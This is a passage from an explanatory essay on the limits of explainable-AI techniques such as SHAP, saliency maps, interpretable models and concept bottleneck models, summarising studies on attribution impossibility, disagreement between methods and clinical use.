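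|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Risk rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Risk falls |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Risk stays the same |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | Risk rises |

An attribution of 0.3 is compatible with all three possible effects of a small increase, and an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that the marker has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution technique with two properties:

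- It is complete, which means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- It is linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour of interest near the patient with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition.

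The proof works much like the table. For any behaviour near the patient and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with both, by adjusting its output far from the patient until the score comes out right. Someone who sees only the score can't tell such models apart. For any rule that turns scores into verdicts, it follows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a warning among the models that depend on the feature, and specificity is the lowest probability of no warning among those that don't. If a rule gives a warning at least 80% of the time for every model that uses the tag, it also gives one about 80% of the time or more for some models that ignore the tag. An engineer could do as well by ignoring the scores and giving a warning at random in 80% of cases.

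This is a worst-case result, and the models that engineers train in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no technique did well on the images. The image test was rather artificial because each feature was a single pixel, whereas a hospital tag covers many.

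The theorem applies only to some attributions and some questions. If the model is a weighted sum, the usual techniques describe it correctly. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable, and it would distinguish all four models in the table. The theorem also doesn't cover counterfactual explanations, concept activation or interpretable models, or whether an explanation helps a doctor. Completeness can even help with a different question, because it lets Shapley values divide a gap in approval rates exactly among the features.

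An engineer can also answer the original question by changing the feature and running the model again. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. That guarantee requires a limit on how fast the model's output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Pasting a suspected tag onto an X-ray and rerunning the model takes far less computation.

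*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together, so some of these limits may come from scoring each feature separately.

### When attributions disagree

Attribution techniques often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such techniques at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several techniques to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Nearly all thought the scores weren't comparable between techniques.

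Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = features that appear in both top-k lists ÷ k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features that also have the same position in both lists. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient techniques on tables, news articles and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of techniques had a rank agreement below 0.1 on their top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

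High agreement can also be misleading. One dataset, from a commercial tool called COMPAS that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend, had only seven features. Any two lists of five features must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 even if one technique picks its features at random.

Explanation techniques can disagree without either being wrong. On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how fast the output would change, while the other two estimate how much a feature has contributed. This supports the premise that techniques measure different things, but LIME and SHAP can also differ because of sampling noise or arbitrary settings.

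When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions, participants who chose between them often gave reasons unrelated to the model. A third of the reasons concerned the technique's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned how well an explanation matched the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, which is risky for an engineer looking for bias. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

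*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation techniques agree. This could give the engineer one consistent answer, but that answer could still be wrong. For the untagged patient in the fever-and-tag example, Shapley values and integrated gradients both gave the tag a score of 0, although adding a tag would have set off the alarm.

Clinicians seem less troubled by such conflicts. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the top three factors from each of two explanation techniques. For one patient, one technique ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first,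 but the other technique's list didn't include it. For the other patient, both lists included the right sign, in different positions.

The clinicians were not very concerned about the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. A nurse said that even with a poor explanation, staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient. If clinicians are going to examine the patient anyway, which of the two lists is better matters little. However, three participants worried that ambiguous factors would cause confusion.

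However, every alert in the interviews was correct, so the study can't show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a false alert. It does suggest that a disagreement between explanations that is a serious problem for an engineer can be minor for a nurse. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. Participants wanted short, optional explanations, which would suit a busy ward but not an audit.

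### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two simple tests to identify heatmaps that would look reassuring whatever the model had learned. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise the training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

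Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the parameters, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. This helps explain the results for hand X-rays, where guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag but also produced the most false alarms.

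Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the heatmap still showed a bird's shape, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. A person might well see the same bird and miss this change, even though a computer could detect it. A technique can therefore respond to changes in the model without making them noticeable to the person looking at the heatmap.

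Sarpong and Commey describe these tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a heatmap can pass both and still be useless for a particular task. Later work questions whether they are fully reliable even as a minimum standard. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results depended on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that noisy heatmaps tend to score better on randomisation tests, and that a heatmap may score well for changing even when the model's output hardly changes. A failed test is a good reason to be suspicious of a technique, but a hospital shouldn't choose or reject one based on these tests alone.

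### Interpretable models

The theorem and the heatmap tests concern post hoc explanations. Interpretable models avoid both problems because people can read the computation itself, so they are the strongest candidate for serving all three goals. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models instead of explanations of models nobody can follow.

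Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it reproduced everything the model did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the explanation uses the same features as the model. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and accused the tool of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

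This argument counts against explanations that imitate a whole model, but a statement about one prediction can still be accurate. For example, "Without the tag, this patient's risk would be 0.3" exactly describes the pneumonia formula's output, although it leaves out most of what the formula does.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge can also see what the three rules leave out, but may not know that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is.

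The evidence on accuracy is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. For images, Rudin argues only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Rudin has proposed banning uninterpretable models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives, unless the organisation that wants to use one, such as a hospital or court, can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

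### A visible formula that made errors harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 members of the public to test whether people decide better with an interpretable model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with advice from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

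People who saw this short formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it. But they followed the model's predictions for ordinary apartments about as closely as people who got predictions from the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. In every condition of the first experiment, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for whether the number of bathrooms made sense. The table compares how far people moved away from that price with and without the formula.

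| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated prices before seeing the model | No clear effect (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Shorter task | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4, warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No clear effect (p > 0.99) |

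People who could see the $350,000 for each bathroom were therefore less likely to correct the high prediction it produced. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. A simple warning removed the effect, which fits this explanation. In the first two experiments, participants had also just guessed the model's prediction. Those with the short formula guessed more accurately, so they may have stayed closer to a number that was too high.

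The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors might react differently to a formula in their own field. The one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment was also invented, so it had no true price. But the experiments give the clearest example of one explanation serving one goal and failing another. The researchers found the flaw by reading the formula, then used it to design the misleading apartment. They knew the model and had time to look for cases where it would fail, while participants saw the same formula but were busy estimating a price.

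The effect on trust was also weak. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions. The second experiment didn't reproduce this difference. An interpretable model may still be the best choice for an auditor, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers its formula only when they ask for it.

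### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which compute their predictions from concepts such as "cloudy patch", are supposed to bring some of these advantages to images. Ideally, the engineer could inspect the concepts for signs of bias, the doctor could correct a wrong one, and both could see what produced the prediction.

The main known problem is leakage, which means that the concept values carry information beyond their names. For example, the first stage might report 0.95 for a cloudy patch on a tagged X-ray and 0.85 for the same patch without a tag. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

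leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, the extra 8 points must come from hidden information. Because of this leakage, accuracy may fall when a doctor correctly changes a concept's value from 0.85 to exactly 1, since her change removes information that the second stage was using.

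Leakage depends partly on how the model is trained. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers have found leakage both when developers train the two stages together and when they train the second stage on the first stage's estimates. Developers can instead train the second stage on the true concept labels. They can also round each concept to yes or no, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this weakens leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report the opposite about yes-or-no concepts. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because rounding removes decimals that could carry extra information.

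Sinha and Zhang describe other failures that would matter to the hospital. In one study, models still gave values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it. In another, heatmaps for individual concepts highlighted irrelevant background. Attackers can also make small changes to an image that add or remove concepts without changing the prediction, so a doctor could receive a different explanation for the same diagnosis. None of the ten designs that Sinha and Zhang compared solved all the problems they listed.

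Newer designs may fix leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a test that shuffles the concepts. If a model relies on their meanings, its accuracy should then drop to the level of guessing. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an existing one leaked strongly. This is encouraging, although the developers tested their own design. Even without leakage, somebody would have to choose the right concepts, and people would have to notice when one was wrong, which the visible apartment formula failed to help them do.

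### Testing in place of explanation

Some critics think medicine should stop looking for an explanation that reassures doctors. Ghassemi and colleagues, in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, argue that current techniques can help describe how a model behaves in general, but not decide whether to trust its output for an individual patient. They prefer rigorous validation. Other critics point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown they work.

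Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, reply that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images, where a highlighted area doesn't show what the model recognised there. Body mass index and blood glucose in a patient's record have clear meanings, so a doctor can consider whether they are sensible reasons for a prediction. This is plausible, but the feature list for sepsis also named its features and had no measurable effect on doses.

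Cinà and colleagues argue that validation doesn't require a choice between testing and explaining. They agree that an explanation can't replace a trial, but point out that trials are slow and expensive, and that their participants often differ from ordinary patients. They also say that developers discard most models before any trial because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures for this, but it is a sensible use of explanations because it saves the cost of testing models with obvious flaws. Finally, they question the comparison with drugs, because medicine already requires specialists to understand some complex devices, such as X-ray machines, well enough to control the ways they can fail.

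The two sides disagree more about whether doctors should see explanations at all than about whether one technique could serve everyone. Cinà and colleagues accept that different people will need different techniques. Their case for explanations is strongest for developers and auditors. They propose better training for doctors at the bedside, but they don't show that it would have helped clinicians like those in the Michigan experiment, where heatmaps gave no clear protection against biased ratings.

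### Explanations that question a model

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) reject the idea of a single best technique as a fallacy and divide explanation research in two. "Red" explanations help developers and auditors question a model, so they must be faithful to it but may be complicated. "Blue" explanations need to be simple because they help customers or patients understand a decision. The names come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it.

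This division would stop people from judging a debugging tool by whether the public likes it, which is a common mistake. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers ask for user studies even for techniques that only developers will use. However, these demands can't have had much effect on the field as a whole, since so few papers include a study with people. Engineers are also users, and the blinded study of dog breed classifiers tested whether people could use explanations to reject a flawed model.

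Clinical decisions fit neither group well. A doctor needs an explanation simple enough to read between patients, but it should also help her question a wrong prediction. Biecek and Samek acknowledge that some uses fall between their two groups, and say they kept only two so that people would remember them. They also say a technique is good if it measurably benefits its particular user, and that standard is more helpful here than the colour groups.

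### Guides for choosing a technique

If the right technique depends on the goal, developers need a way to choose. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya and colleagues, 2019), from IBM, sorts techniques by questions such as whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, and whether they want an explanation of one prediction or of the model's overall behaviour. These questions could keep an engineer from mistaking an explanation of one prediction for an account of the whole model. But a technique that fits the question can still give a wrong or unusable answer. For example, some heatmaps barely depend on the model, even though heatmaps are meant to show where it finds its evidence.

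In 2022, Liao and colleagues surveyed specialists in explainable AI and members of the public about which qualities of an explanation matter most for different purposes, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. Such a survey can help developers decide what to measure, but it can't establish which technique will work, because people often prefer explanations that don't help them, as they did with the written explanations of chest X-rays.

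Cinà and colleagues suggest that medical guidelines could allow any explanation technique but require developers to justify their choice. Rahman and colleagues' interviews contributed to a checklist for evaluating explanations during development and trials. They say it could increase trust and reduce risks. To test a guide or checklist, researchers could give teams of engineers a mix of sound models and models with planted flaws, let only half of the teams use the guide or checklist, and count how many flaws each team finds and how many sound models it rejects. For clinical decisions, they could compare doctors who see the explanation and the prediction with doctors who see only the prediction.
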